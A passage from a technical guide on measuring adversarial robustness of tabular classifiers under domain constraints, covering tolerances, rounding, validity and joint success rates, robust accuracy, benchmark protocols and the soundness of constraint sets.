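The instalment has to be recomputed after the amount is rounded. The attack's figure of 335.41 matches the unrounded amount of 10,098.40, but for 10,098 the formula gives 335.3981, so the old figure would be 1.2 cents too high.

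A stricter checker would reject the row because the number of open accounts changed. Copying the old value back is usually more realistic, since the lender gets this number from the credit bureau whatever the attacker submits. This is fair only if the model then scores the row with the restored value of 8.

### Why the prediction comes after the rounding

Suppose the network's prediction changes from "will default" to "will repay" once the amount passes 10,098.20. The attack produces a row with an amount of 10,098.40, which fools the network, but rounding the amount to 10,098 changes the prediction back. A program that takes the prediction before rounding and checks the constraints afterwards would report a success, although neither version of the row is both misclassified and valid. It would also miss a row that fools the network only after rounding.

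Attacks that look for the smallest change are the most likely to be undone by correction, because they stop just past the point where the model's answer changes. Silva and colleagues ran one of them, BoundaryAttack, on their network traffic classifier. It changed the model's answer on 68.8% of rows without correction, but on only 9.4% when rounding and one-hot correction were applied afterwards. When the attack aimed for the answer "benign", it succeeded on all 737 rows before correction. In the corrected run, the model classified only 90 of them as benign, 19 as a different attack class, and the other 628 as it had originally.

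An attack can avoid some of these losses by trying more than one rounding. In the loan example, 10,099 would still fool the network. The attack should do this search, and the checker should test the finished row it receives.

### Tolerance

An exact test of the instalment formula rejects the genuine 36-month loan, because the formula gives 332.1431 and the lender charges 332.14. The half-cent allowance from the section on the grammar is enough if the lender rounds to the nearest cent. Some lenders may always round up, which can add almost a full cent, so a tolerance of 0.01 is safer.

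Floating-point error is a common problem in data validation. tidyverse's *Floating point* advises against testing whether a computed price times quantity equals a total, and suggests comparing rounded values or limiting the difference instead. For loans, limiting the difference is more reliable, because computed values such as 332.1449 and 332.1451 differ by only 0.0002 but round to different cents.

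Inequalities need a tolerance too, and here the strict and non-strict signs should move in opposite directions. RAD-tools' *Source code for radtools.numerical*, part of a Python package for physics, reads the comparisons as follows, with ε now standing for the tolerance:

| Formula | Test with tolerance ε |
|---|---|
| a < b | a < b − ε |
| a ≤ b | a ≤ b + ε |
| a = b | abs(a − b) ≤ ε |
| a ≠ b | abs(a − b) > ε |

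This ensures that exactly one of a < b and a ≥ b is true for any pair of numbers. It also fixes a weakness of checking penalties against a tolerance, which can let a URL with no slashes pass the rule b > 0 if the tolerance is larger than the small constant in the penalty.

One tolerance rarely suits every formula. A tolerance of 0.01, or one cent, is about right for an instalment. But if a table stores an annual rate of 12% as 0.12, the same tolerance on the rule that the monthly rate is a twelfth of the annual rate accepts any monthly rate from 0 to 2%, when the correct value is 1%. For counts, the tolerance must stay below 1, because a tolerance of 1 would accept a borrower with 21 open accounts out of 20 total accounts.

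### Absolute and relative tolerance

An absolute tolerance allows the same error on every loan, whereas a relative tolerance allows an error proportional to the value. On the 10,000 loan, a relative tolerance of 0.003% allows an error of about one cent in the instalment. The table applies the same relative tolerance to other loans at 1% over 36 months.

| Loan | Exact instalment | Stored | Deviation | Absolute tolerance of 0.01 | Error allowed by 0.003% |
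|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.2143 | 33.21 | 0.0043 | accepts | 0.0010, rejects |
| 10,000 | 332.1431 | 332.14 | 0.0031 | accepts | 0.0100, accepts |
| 1,000,000 | 33,214.3098 | 33,214.31 | 0.0002 | accepts | 0.9964, accepts |

The relative tolerance rejects a genuine small loan but would accept an error of almost 1.00 in the large loan's instalment. Raising it to about 0.015% would accept every 1,000 loan whose instalment is rounded to the nearest cent, but would also allow an error of about 5.00 on the million. An absolute tolerance fits better because rounding to the cent produces the same maximum error whatever the size of the loan.

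Other errors grow with the loan. Suppose the lender charges 10% a year and the table stores the monthly rate to four decimals, as 0.0083 instead of 0.008333. An instalment computed from the stored rate is then about 0.02 too low on a loan of 1,000, 0.19 too low on 10,000 and 18.78 too low on 1,000,000. The allowance for such a table needs both a fixed and a proportional part, for example 0.01 plus 0.06% of the instalment. Recovering the unrounded rate is better.

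TDDA, a Python data-validation library, applies a tolerance to minimum and maximum values as a proportion of the limit. With a tolerance of 1%, a maximum of 35,000 becomes 35,350. A minimum of 0 stays at 0, because 1% of 0 is 0, so a value of −0.0000001 caused by rounding would still fail.

### Scaled features and 32-bit arithmetic

If the checker skips the first step and works on columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.01 allows much larger errors. It allows an error of 14.85 for instalments that run from 15 to 1,500, and 340 for amounts that run from 1,000 to 35,000. A scaled tolerance of 0.1 would accept the impossible 60-month loan, whose instalment is 109.70 too high, or 0.074 after scaling. A one-cent tolerance on the instalment is about 0.0000067 after scaling.

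Many attack evaluations do check in scaled units, with much smaller tolerances. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), which tests attacks on inputs between 0 and 1, found leftover deviations of about 0.00000001 and attributed them to floating-point precision. It used a tolerance of 0.000002 for some of its checks. On the loan columns, that tolerance would be 0.3 cents for the instalment and 6.8 cents for the amount, which is reasonable.

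Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The scaled value of a 10,000 loan is 9,000/34,000. If a program stores that value in 32 bits and undoes the scaling in 64-bit arithmetic, the amount comes back as about 10,000.0005. A checker that requires an exact whole number, or an exact match with an immutable original value, would reject the unmodified loan.

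The instalment formula magnifies such errors because it raises 1 + R to a high power. The 32-bit number nearest to 1.01 is about 1.00999999. Using it in the formula makes the instalment on the million loan 2.6 cents too high, even if every later step is exact, so a genuine loan fails the check at a tolerance of 0.01. On the 10,000 loan the error is only 0.03 cents. Running the check in 64-bit arithmetic removes the problem with almost no extra computation. In the TabularBench documentation, the example that computes penalties converts the rows to 32 bits, but the example of the final check doesn't, so a penalty that is zero during the attack may not be exactly zero in the final check.

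### Undefined and missing values

Ordering comparisons with "not a number", the result of 0/0, are always false, so whether a row with an undefined value passes depends on how the check is written. A checker that accepts a row when the deviation is at most the tolerance will reject this row, while one that rejects a row when the deviation exceeds the tolerance will accept it. The result of the penalty max(0, a − b) also depends on the implementation. If a − b is undefined, Python's built-in `max(0, a - b)` returns 0, which means "satisfied", while the equivalent function in the numerical library NumPy returns "not a number".

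How a checker handles division by zero can matter a lot for botnet traffic, where a rule sets a limit of 1,500 bytes per packet. Most ports are probably idle in any one minute, with zero bytes and zero packets, so a checker that counts 0/0 as a failure could reject nearly every genuine row. With TabularBench's `SafeDivision`, a fallback of 0 lets idle ports pass, but it also accepts a row with 500 bytes in zero packets. Writing the rule as bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets avoids both mistakes.

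An undefined value sometimes means the row is impossible. The logarithmic version of the instalment formula contains log(I / (I − L · R)). On a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month, the first month's interest is 100, so an instalment of 90 makes the fraction −9, which has no real logarithm. The checker should reject this row, because a borrower who pays less than the interest never clears the debt. No general rule covers both this loan and the idle port, so whoever writes each formula has to decide what an undefined result means. The checker should also count undefined results separately from violations.

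Missing entries raise the same question. In a database, a CHECK constraint passes when a blank makes its result unknown. In Python, a blank stored as "not a number" makes most comparisons false, so the same rule rejects the same row. If the table has a yes/no column that records the blank, the author can write the choice into the formula:

missing = 1 ∨ I ≤ 0.4 · income

A constraint that limits an instalment to 40% of monthly income only for applicants who stated an income would let an attacker avoid the limit by leaving the income blank. This is a real weakness if the lender's form allows blanks. If the form requires an answer, a second constraint should forbid new blanks.

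Whether one column is blank can also depend on whether another is. Synthetic Data Vault, a library that generates artificial tables, has a constraint for columns such as city and country that must be either both blank or both filled. If a yes/no column records whether each value is blank, the rule is that the two yes/no values in a row must match. The checker has to apply this rule before any preparation step fills in the blanks.

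### Combining the results

A valid row has to pass every formula, a test that Ben-Tov and colleagues call compliance.

A checker should compare each constraint's deviation with the tolerance before adding the deviations up. If a row deviates by 0.001 on each of 360 constraints, every one passes a tolerance of 0.01, but the sum is 0.36 and fails. Squaring the deviations first causes the opposite error, because a deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and passes.

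Some work reports the size of the violations instead of whether each row is valid. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) sums the squared violations of six relations in a tabular task. Its method, CARDIFF, had the smallest total, about a tenth of the next-best attack's. The total measures progress towards validity but doesn't determine how many rows are valid. A hundred rows that each violate one relation by 0.1 have a total of 1, as do 99 rows with no violations and one that violates a relation by 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first group has no valid rows and the second has 99.

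### The checker in TabularBench

TabularBench's `ConstraintChecker` takes a list of constraints and a tolerance, and its `check_constraints` method tests a whole table of rows. Two people using the same formulas can get different results if they choose different tolerances, so a published result should state the tolerance. A user can also set a tolerance for a single equality with `EqualConstraint`, which is better when formulas use different units.

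According to TabularBench's *Attacks*, the attack takes two sets of constraints, one for the search and one for the final check. With separate sets, a tester can model an attacker who knows only some of the rules. The search could also use a tighter tolerance, say half a cent, than the final check, so that later rounding doesn't make a valid row fail. A separate class, `ObjectiveCalculator`, measures the success rate together with constraint satisfaction.

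The setting `eps_margin` is a margin on the size of the change, not a constraint tolerance. By default, the largest change allowed to any one feature is 8/255, or about 0.031, a value familiar from image research. The benchmark's published results instead limit the Euclidean distance to 0.5.

### Running the check on untouched rows

Before judging altered rows, a tester should run genuine rows through the same code, including the scaling and its reversal, and report the share that pass. The TabularBench documentation states that all constraints hold in the datasets it provides, so a share below 100% on those tables would point to a setup mistake, such as columns in the wrong order or too small a tolerance. If the bounds are the training set's minimum and maximum values, the genuine rows should come from outside that set, because training rows satisfy those bounds automatically.

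The same test helps to choose a tolerance. If a lender rounds to the nearest cent, the deviations in the instalment are spread evenly between 0 and 0.005. Almost no genuine loan passes at a tolerance of 0, about a fifth pass at 0.001, and all pass at 0.005. If the lender always rounds up, only about half pass at 0.005, so the tolerance should be 0.01. The tester should stop raising the tolerance when the share of genuine loans that pass levels off, because a single mistyped instalment could require accepting errors of 100 before every row passes.

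When an original row fails, the first check is how many others fail the same formula. If thousands do, the formula or the code is probably wrong. Song, Zhu and Wang (2017) point out in *Constraint-Variance Tolerant Data Repairing* that the constraints used to clean data are often imprecise, and that an oversimplified one flags correct records as errors. If a single row fails by a wide margin, the record is more likely to be wrong and should be checked against its source. If the record is a genuine exception, the constraint is soft.

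Rows that still fail after this should be left out of the attack test, and the tester should report how many there were. If 50 of 1,000 attacked rows break a rule because of their immutable features, no attack can produce a valid version of them. Simonetto and colleagues count invalid rows as correctly classified, so under their scoring the model's accuracy under attack cannot fall below 5%, even if the attacker fools it on every other row.

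Some original rows already break a soft constraint. A tester who wants to keep these rows can require that an altered row break no rule that its original satisfied. Ben-Tov and colleagues exclude such rows when they test mined constraints by breaking known rules on purpose, so that any failure comes from the rule they broke.

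## The validity rate and how it is reported

A checker passes or fails each altered row, and a study summarises the results for hundreds or thousands of rows as a percentage. The same results can give very different percentages, depending on what the tester counts as a success and which rows the tester includes in the denominator.

### One attack, several percentages

As an invented example, suppose a tester has 1,000 loans, 200 of which ended in default, and a model that classifies 70% of each group correctly. The tester attacks every loan, gets one altered row for each, and checks it.

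| Original loans | Rows | Altered row valid | Altered row misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, model right | 140 | 84 | 105 | 56 |
| Defaulted, model wrong | 60 | 48 | 60 | 48 |
| Repaid, model right | 560 | 448 | 168 | 112 |
| Repaid, model wrong | 240 | 192 | 240 | 192 |
| All | 1,000 | 772 | 573 | 408 |

The validity rate is the share of altered rows that satisfy the constraint set, here 77.2%. The misclassification rate is the share that the model gets wrong, here 57.3%. The joint success rate counts only original rows for which the same altered row is both valid and misclassified, which gives 40.8%.

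That last figure is still too generous to the attack. The model was already wrong about 300 of the loans before anyone altered them, and those loans supply 240 of the 408 successes. Changing the denominator changes the rate a great deal:

| Rows counted | Successes | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All loans | 408 of 1,000 | 40.8% |
| Loans the model had classified correctly | 168 of 700 | 24.0% |
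| Defaulted loans | 104 of 200 | 52.0% |
| Defaulted loans the model had classified correctly | 56 of 140 | 40.0% |

The 40.0% is the most useful figure for a lender, because borrowers whom the model would approve anyway don't need an attack, and no borrower would alter an application to get refused.

The same results can be reported as robust accuracy, the share of rows the model still classifies correctly under attack. In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues attacked only rows of the critical class, such as rejected loans or phishing pages. They left rows that the model already misclassified unaltered and counted them as errors. If an altered row was invalid, such as an impossible loan, they treated the attack as failed and counted the row as correctly classified. Of the 200 defaulted loans above, the model misclassified 60 before any attack and 56 more after a valid alteration, which leaves 84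 correct and a robust accuracy of 42%.

Other ways of treating the invalid rows give much lower figures. Ignoring validity gives 35 loans still classified correctly, or 17.5%. Deleting the invalid rows leaves 144 rows, of which 28 are classified correctly, or 19.4%.

Simonetto and colleagues calculate robust accuracy by multiplying the accuracy on unaltered rows by one minus the joint success rate among correctly classified rows, which here gives 0.70 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.42. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack success rate only if the attack starts from correctly classified rows. Their formula for the attack success rate divides the misclassified altered rows by all the altered rows, with no check for validity. A study that uses this formula without first removing invalid rows counts impossible loans as successes.

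### Why the joint rate needs its own measurement

Among the 140 defaulted loans that the model had classified correctly, 60% of the altered rows are valid and 75% are misclassified. These two rates don't determine the joint rate, which is the share of rows that are both valid and misclassified. The joint rate is at most 60%, because only 60% of the rows are valid, and at least 35%, because the 40% that are invalid and the 25% that are still classified correctly make up at most 65% of the rows. Multiplying the rates gives 45%, but that assumes validity and misclassification are independent. They often conflict, since larger changes tend to cause more misclassifications and break more rules. In the example the joint rate is 40%.

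With an attack that returns many candidates for each original, even the lower limit disappears. MoEvA2, the search attack from 2021, evolves a whole population of altered rows for each original. Simonetto and colleagues reported three rates for it:

| Model attacked | Originals | Some candidate is valid | Some candidate is misclassified | One candidate is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 4,000 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
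| Loans, random forest | 4,000 | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Botnet, random forest | 389 | 100.00% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Malware, random forest | 1,308 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 39.30% |
| Phishing, random forest | 1,129 | 100.00% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

MoEvA2's validity and misclassification rates on the malware files are both 100%, but its joint rate is 39.30%, or about 514 files. For the other 794 or so, the population contained a valid candidate and a candidate that the forest classified as harmless, but none that was both. This could not have happened if MoEvA2 had returned one row per file. On the loan network the gap is small, about 97 loans.

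The 100% in the validity column is also easier to reach than it looks. MoEvA2 fills its starting population with copies of the original row, which is valid and at distance zero. It then keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on all three objectives, and nothing can beat the original on distance or constraint penalty. Selection can still drop the original when too many candidates qualify, but a valid row will nearly always survive, even if that row is the original. In the invented example, adding the original to each candidate list would raise the validity rate from 60% to 100% and leave the joint rate at 40%.

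The caption to these results says that a candidate counts as valid only if it lies within the distance limit, but it describes the misclassification rate only as disregarding the constraints. Some of the misclassified malware candidates may therefore have exceeded the distance limit, whether or not they also violated the constraints.

An attack can also have a high validity rate without producing any valid adversarial examples. Simonetto and colleagues ran an older attack on decision trees, which ignores the constraints, against the botnet forest. After the attack, 79.36% of the rows were valid and 13.02% were misclassified, but no row was both.

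Testers can also divide by the number of candidates instead of the number of originals. Suppose an attack produces 100 candidates for each of ten loans. If one candidate per loan succeeds, the success rate is 1% of candidates and 100% of loans. If 90 candidates succeed for one loan and none for the rest, it is 9% of candidates and 10% of loans. An attacker needs only one row that works, so the rate per original is the better measure if the attacker can tell which candidate to submit, by querying the model or using a copy of it. An attacker who gets one try at an unseen model can't tell, so the tester should fix a rule in advance for picking one candidate.

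### Robust accuracy under CAA

CAA, the Constrained Adaptive Attack that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, set the standard for these measurements. It runs CAPGD, the fast gradient attack with repair, and then the slower MoEvA2 search only on the rows where CAPGD failed. CAA outperformed every other attack they tried in 17 of 20 pairings of a table with a neural network, and it ran up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone.

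Running both attacks matters because either one alone can make a model look safe. On botnet traffic, CAPGD left a TabNet network's accuracy at 96.1%, the same as without an attack. *TabularBench*, which ran CAA on more than 200 models, reports a robust accuracy of 0.0% for the same architecture.

Djilani and colleagues later ran both attacks on the pretrained models TabPFNv2 and TabICL and on several conventional ones. CAPGD needs gradients, so it can't attack tree models such as XGBoost. STG is a neural network that learns which features to ignore. All figures are percentages.

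| Model | Loans: no attack | Loans: CAA | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | – | 16.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | – | 48.3 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |

On phishing pages, TabICL is the most robust of the three neural models under CAPGD but the least robust under CAA. A model's robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack.

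The results also depend on how long the attack runs. Djilani and colleagues found that raising the search from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the robust accuracy of both pretrained models on phishing pages but made no real difference on loans. In the 2021 results, MoEvA2 fooled the undefended loan network on 84% of loans after 12 generations, but needed 100 generations to reach the same rate against the defended networks. Stopping the test at generation 12 would have made the defences seem far stronger than they were.

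All the figures in the table cover only the critical class. Djilani and colleagues state that their measure is recall, the share of that class the model catches. A model that rejected every loan applicant would therefore have a robust accuracy of 100%. *TabularBench* reports a TabNet network for loans that, after adversarial training (training on attacked rows), had an accuracy of 0.0% both with and without an attack. About 80% of the loans were repaid, so a network that gave every loan the same answer would have an accuracy of about 20% or 80% over all loans. The 0.0% must refer to defaulted loans only, and the network had apparently learned to approve everyone.

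This is a strong reason to report accuracy on unaltered rows of both classes alongside robust accuracy. Djilani and colleagues do part of this by also reporting the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both classes into account, on the unaltered data.

Adversarial training worked much better on other networks, raising the robust accuracy of a TabTransformer on loans from 7.9% to 70.3% and of an STG network on phishing pages from 58.0% to 90.0%. *TabularBench* also compared attacks that respect the constraints with attacks that ignore them. For networks with standard training, robustness to one did not predict robustness to the other. *TabularBench* concludes that ignoring the constraints overestimates robustness. That holds if invalid rows count as failed attacks, but if they count as successes, as in the 17.5% above, robustness can be underestimated.

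Published robust accuracies also vary between papers, even for the same network. Djilani and colleagues reused the benchmark's networks, but the TabTransformer on loans has a robust accuracy of 7.9% in one paper and 5.6% in the other. That gap is larger than the 0.4-point spread across their five runs. Accuracy without an attack also differs (69.5% and 70.2%), so the two papers probably attacked different samples of loans.

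### Filtering afterwards, or constraints inside the attack

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues keep the table, the model, the size limit and the random seeds the same and change only the handling of constraints. There are four protocols:

- Protocol A runs CAPGD without the domain constraints and counts everything it returns.
- Protocol B takes the same altered rows and filters out the invalid ones afterwards.
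- Protocol C1 repairs the row after every step of the attack. For loans, the repair recomputes the instalment. For the other tables, it restores the one-hot blocks.
- Protocol C2 does the same and also freezes the features that the attacker could not change.

Accuracy here means PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks rare positive cases above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of positives, which is 0.2 for the loan data. A valid flip is a row that satisfies the constraints and whose prediction changed. The results below are averages over three runs on an undefended neural network.

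| Protocol | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: valid flips | Online payments: PR-AUC | Online payments: valid flips | Simulated payments: PR-AUC | Simulated payments: valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| A | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 | 0.626 | 0.0 |
| C1 | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
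| C2 | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

On the loans, the network looks useless under protocol A and almost untouched under protocol B. Protocol C2 shows that it is vulnerable. Using valid loans, the attack lowered PR-AUC to 0.105, which is about the minimum when a fifth of the rows are positive, so it had almost reversed the network's ranking. Under B, the attack failed to produce valid rows because it wasn't designed to.

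The paper says that protocol B removes infeasible rows before computing the score, but the numbers don't fit that description. Under protocol A, the share of valid rows is 0.000 for both payment tables, so removing the infeasible rows would leave almost nothing to score. Yet the PR-AUC under B is identical to the one without an attack. The software evidently replaced each invalid altered row with the original, which matches the convention behind robust accuracy. That would also explain why only 99.8% of the loans are valid after filtering, since some of the originals may break a rule themselves.

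Freezing features made the attack on loans look stronger, which is odd for a restriction. Under C1, the share of flips that are valid is 0.732, so there were about 2,830 flips in total, almost exactly as many as under C2. Freezing features therefore barely changed the number of flips but made all of them valid, probably by stopping the attack from breaking rules that the instalment repair doesn't cover, such as the one on open and total accounts. For online payments, freezing features weakened the attack as expected. Valid flips fell from 93.7 to 4.3 because the network relies mostly on features that a fraudster can't edit.

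Zeng and colleagues call the share of flips that are valid the "filtered success rate". It is 1.000 for the loans under both B and C2, although one rate is based on about 4 rows and the other on 2,832. Because the rate is a share of flips, it doesn't measure how often the attack works. The paper also reports the number of valid flips, but without a denominator. The sampling it describes implies a test set of about 26,800 loans, of which roughly 5,360 defaulted. The 2,832 flips are 11% of all the loans, or 53% of the defaulted ones if the attack flipped only those.

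The PR-AUC under C1 also needs careful interpretation because it includes invalid rows. On online payments, only 45.3% of the altered rows were valid, so the low score of 0.079 reflects many payments that could not exist.

The protocol also affects which model or defence looks best. Under filtering, the undefended loan network scores 0.306, so it seems to need almost no defence. Under C2 it scores 0.105, and adversarial training raises that to 0.316. Clipping extreme inputs, another defence, leaves the score at 0.105.

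The benchmark compares types of model using Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. On online payments, the neural network ranks first of three under protocol A, with a score of 0.109, and last under B, with 0.432, while XGBoost moves from last to first. The neural network scores almost the same under B as it does without an attack, so the ranking under B probably just reflects which model is most accurate on ordinary data. Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack under C1 or C2, so neither ranking shows which model best withstands valid attacks.

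### Violation rates and violation sizes

Some reports break invalidity down by rule, which helps with diagnosis because a single rule that rejects most of the rows points to a missing repair step or a mistake in the formula. But the validity rate can't be calculated from the violation rates of individual rules. If each of 360 rules is broken by 0.5% of altered rows, the share of fully valid rows could be anywhere from 0% to 99.5%. If the violations were independent, it would be about 16%.

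The size of a violation helps distinguish nearly valid rows from implausible ones. In the invented example, 49 of the 140 altered rows fool the model but are invalid. If most of them miss the correct instalment by a few cents, recomputing it would probably turn many into successes. If they miss by 100, recomputing it might not, because a correction that large can change the model's answer. The median deviation for each rule, in that rule's units, is more informative than the sum over all rows.

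Papers on attacks that project rows onto the constraints often compare the validity rate before and after projection. Ben-Tov and colleagues also report the joint success rate, the share of rows that are both valid and misclassified. Suppose a solver raises the valid rows among the 140 from 84 to 126, while the misclassified rows fall from 105 to 70 and the rows that are both rise from 56 to 63. The validity rate rises by 30 percentage points, but the joint success rate rises by only 5. In the 2021 botnet experiment with a solver, every row became valid and none fooled the network.

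### What published studies enforce

A validity rate covers only the rules that a study enforces or checks. All 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues measure how well the attack fools the model, and 44 address feasibility in some form. Of the 28 that handle relations between features, 19 enforce them explicitly (by projection, a solver or a penalty) and 13 do so implicitly, so at least four do both.

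Most implicit methods train a generator to imitate the table, on the assumption that it will learn the relations. The review cites a finding that up to 99% of rows from such generators can violate the constraints, so "implicitly enforced" is a poor substitute for a measured validity rate. If only explicit enforcement counts, about a third of the studies could be expected to produce rows that satisfy their stated relations.

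*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports no validity rate. It lets the attacker change every feature, and the only limits are the size of the change and the range of each feature seen in the attacked sample. The paper claims to measure weakness in the model's input space and does not claim that the altered rows are possible network traffic.

The paper's reporting is otherwise careful. It attacks only rows that the model had classified correctly, repeats each setting five times, and compares the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. At the largest size, the attack changed XGBoost's answer on 64.7% of rows in one of the paper's two tables, while noise changed it on 26.1%. For TabICL on the other table at that size, the difference between attack and noise shrank to 0.6 points, so the attack's direction hardly mattered. A comparable control for constrained attacks would draw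 random valid changes within the same limit and report how many fool the model.

The rates in that paper aren't an upper limit on what a constrained attacker could do, because a different attack might succeed more often even with the constraints. In 2021, for example, MoEvA2 with the constraints succeeded more often against the loan network than PGD did without them.

### What a report needs to state

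The most useful thing a tester can publish is the count of originals in each combination of outcomes. For the 140 defaulted loans that the model had classified correctly, the counts are:

| | Misclassified | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 56 | 28 |
| Invalid | 49 | 7 |

Readers can compute every rate for these rows from the four counts, using whichever convention they prefer. If the attack returns several candidates per original, the table needs a rule for choosing one, and the joint rate over all candidates must appear separately.

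Reporting counts also shows when a sample is small. In the 2021 tests of engineered constraints as a defence, the attack's success rate on the botnet forest rose from 5.41% to 6.63%. With 389 rows, that is a rise from about 21 successes to about 26, which could easily be chance.

To repeat the measurement, another tester would also need:

- the constraint set itself, with its version and the list of immutable features, since papers on the loan data give both 9 and 10 relations;
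- the tolerance for each formula, and whether the check and the prediction used the same finished row;
- the attacked rows: their class, their number, whether the model had classified them correctly, and how many the tester left out because the original broke a rule;
- the distance measure, its limit, and the scaling of the features;
- the attack's settings, including the number of iterations, the number of candidates per row and the random seeds;
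- the treatment of invalid rows, and of rows that the attack returned unchanged;
- the model's accuracy on unaltered rows, for each class.

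## When the constraint set itself is wrong

A tester can follow every step of the last two sections and still report a misleading validity rate, because the rate only measures agreement with the constraint set. The set may lack a rule that all possible rows obey, or include a rule that some possible rows break.

### Completeness and soundness

Let G be the set of rows that some real object could produce. A constraint set Ω is complete if it accepts every row in G, and sound if it accepts no row outside G:

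- complete: if x ∈ G, then x ⊨ Ω
- sound: if x ⊨ Ω, then x ∈ G

A constraint set for loans that only requires open accounts not to exceed total accounts is complete, since every real borrower meets that rule. It isn't sound, because it accepts the 60-month loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14. Adding the instalment formula removes that error. A loan cap of 35,000 taken from old training data would make the set incomplete if the lender now offers 40,000.

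Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that an empty constraint set is complete, because it accepts everything, and that a set of all possible clauses is sound, because it rejects everything. They also prove that Valiant's algorithm, which learns clauses from a table, returns a sound set if its literals can list enough values and the table has no errors. That set is sound because it accepts only the combinations already in the table.

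Their experiments use single-value literals, which generalize to new rows but lose the guarantee. The extra combinations that such a constraint set accepts could be possible but unrecorded rows or impossible ones, and which they are can't be determined from the data.

### Golden constraints

Nobody can list G, so both properties have to be estimated. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of genuine test rows that satisfy the mined constraints. Soundness is harder because it needs impossible rows, which a table of real records doesn't supply. They make some by breaking golden constraints, which are rules that a person has written by hand from knowledge of the domain:

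1. Take a test row that satisfies the mined constraints.
2. Pick a golden constraint and draw a random value that makes the row break it.
3. Check whether the mined constraints now reject the row.
4. Repeat for every such row and every golden constraint.

The estimated soundness is the share of altered rows that the mined constraints reject.

For the bank marketing table, the golden constraints come from earlier work by Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost. Two of the four are the rules about students and administrative staff discussed under soft constraints. Of the other two, one requires the campaign outcome to be "unknown" for every client the bank did not contact in its previous campaign, and the other forbids that value for all other clients.

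The table shows the results on 1,500 test rows. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two estimates, so it is low if either one is low.

| Constraint set | Formulas | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's clauses | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 100 denial constraints, one training row each | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| 5,000 denial constraints, one training row each | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
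| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 training rows each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

The 51,000 clauses perform about as well as 100 denial constraints. They accept nearly all genuine rows but miss more than 90% of the deliberate violations. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 denial constraints for their attacks because it had the highest F1. The same procedure gave sets that accept 95.4% of genuine rows in the phishing table and 84.7% in Adult, the income table.

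Sheatsley and colleagues also checked their clauses against unseen data. Clauses learned from the training rows alone rejected 1.7% of the test connections in the network table and 0.45% of the test phishing pages. The training rows gave 5,874 clauses for network traffic and 2,143 for phishing pages, while the full tables gave only 5,330 and 1,995, so the test rows evidently ruled out 544 and 148 false clauses.

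### Why nearly true constraints reject so many rows

A row has to satisfy every constraint, so even small error rates can reject most genuine rows when there are many constraints. If each constraint wrongly rejects one genuine row in 1,000 and the errors are independent, about 90% of genuine rows satisfy a set of 100 constraints, 37% satisfy 1,000, and less than 1% satisfy 5,000.

The 5,000 denial constraints for the bank data did much better than that. If their errors were independent, a completeness of 88.3% would mean that each constraint rejects about one genuine row in 40,000, although the mining program allows violations of up to 1%. Many of the errors probably fall on the same unusual clients. The program also improves completeness by keeping, for each denial constraint, the training row whose formula holds for the largest share of the data.

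Using 500 training rows per constraint removes much of that protection. Suppose a mined constraint requires that no student be older than a comparison student from the training data. If the comparison student is 35, the constraint rejects few students, but if the comparison student is 24, it rejects everyone older than 24. With 500 comparison rows, some of the limits are strict, and the strictest one determines which students are rejected.

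The 1% allowance also helps soundness by keeping true rules that a typing error would otherwise remove, but it reduces completeness by keeping rules that have genuine exceptions.

### What the soundness score leaves out

The 75.1% is a share of the violations that four golden constraints can generate. Those constraints mention only six of the table's 11 features, and a mined set could miss every rule about account balances without lowering its score. As printed, one of the two contact rules contains the other, so the four rules amount to three.

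The violations also come from random draws, so they are often large, whereas an attack usually makes small changes. For the 36-month loan of 10,000 at 1% a month, suppose the mined constraints allow any instalment from 330 to 335. They would reject about 99.7% of instalments drawn at random between 15 and 1,500. But they would reject none of the instalments an attack could produce by shifting the correct value, 332.14, by up to 2.00 either way.

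A constraint set can also score well by rejecting rows for the wrong reason. The 3.5 million formulas accepted only about 216 of the 1,500 genuine rows, so the 100% was measured on about 864 altered versions of those rows. A set that strict might reject almost any alteration, including harmless ones. A useful control would change the same rows at random without breaking any golden constraint, then count how many the set rejects.

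Some golden constraints aren't strictly true either. A mined set that correctly accepts a married 40-year-old student still loses points for soundness. One golden constraint for the phishing table, that the shares of empty and external links add up to at most 1, holds for only 99.9% of the pages, which suggests rounding errors or a difference in how the features were defined.

### How each error distorts a robustness figure

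If a true constraint is missing, the tester counts impossible rows as successful attacks, and the model looks weaker than it is. A false constraint makes the model look stronger than it is, because the tester discards attacks that would work.

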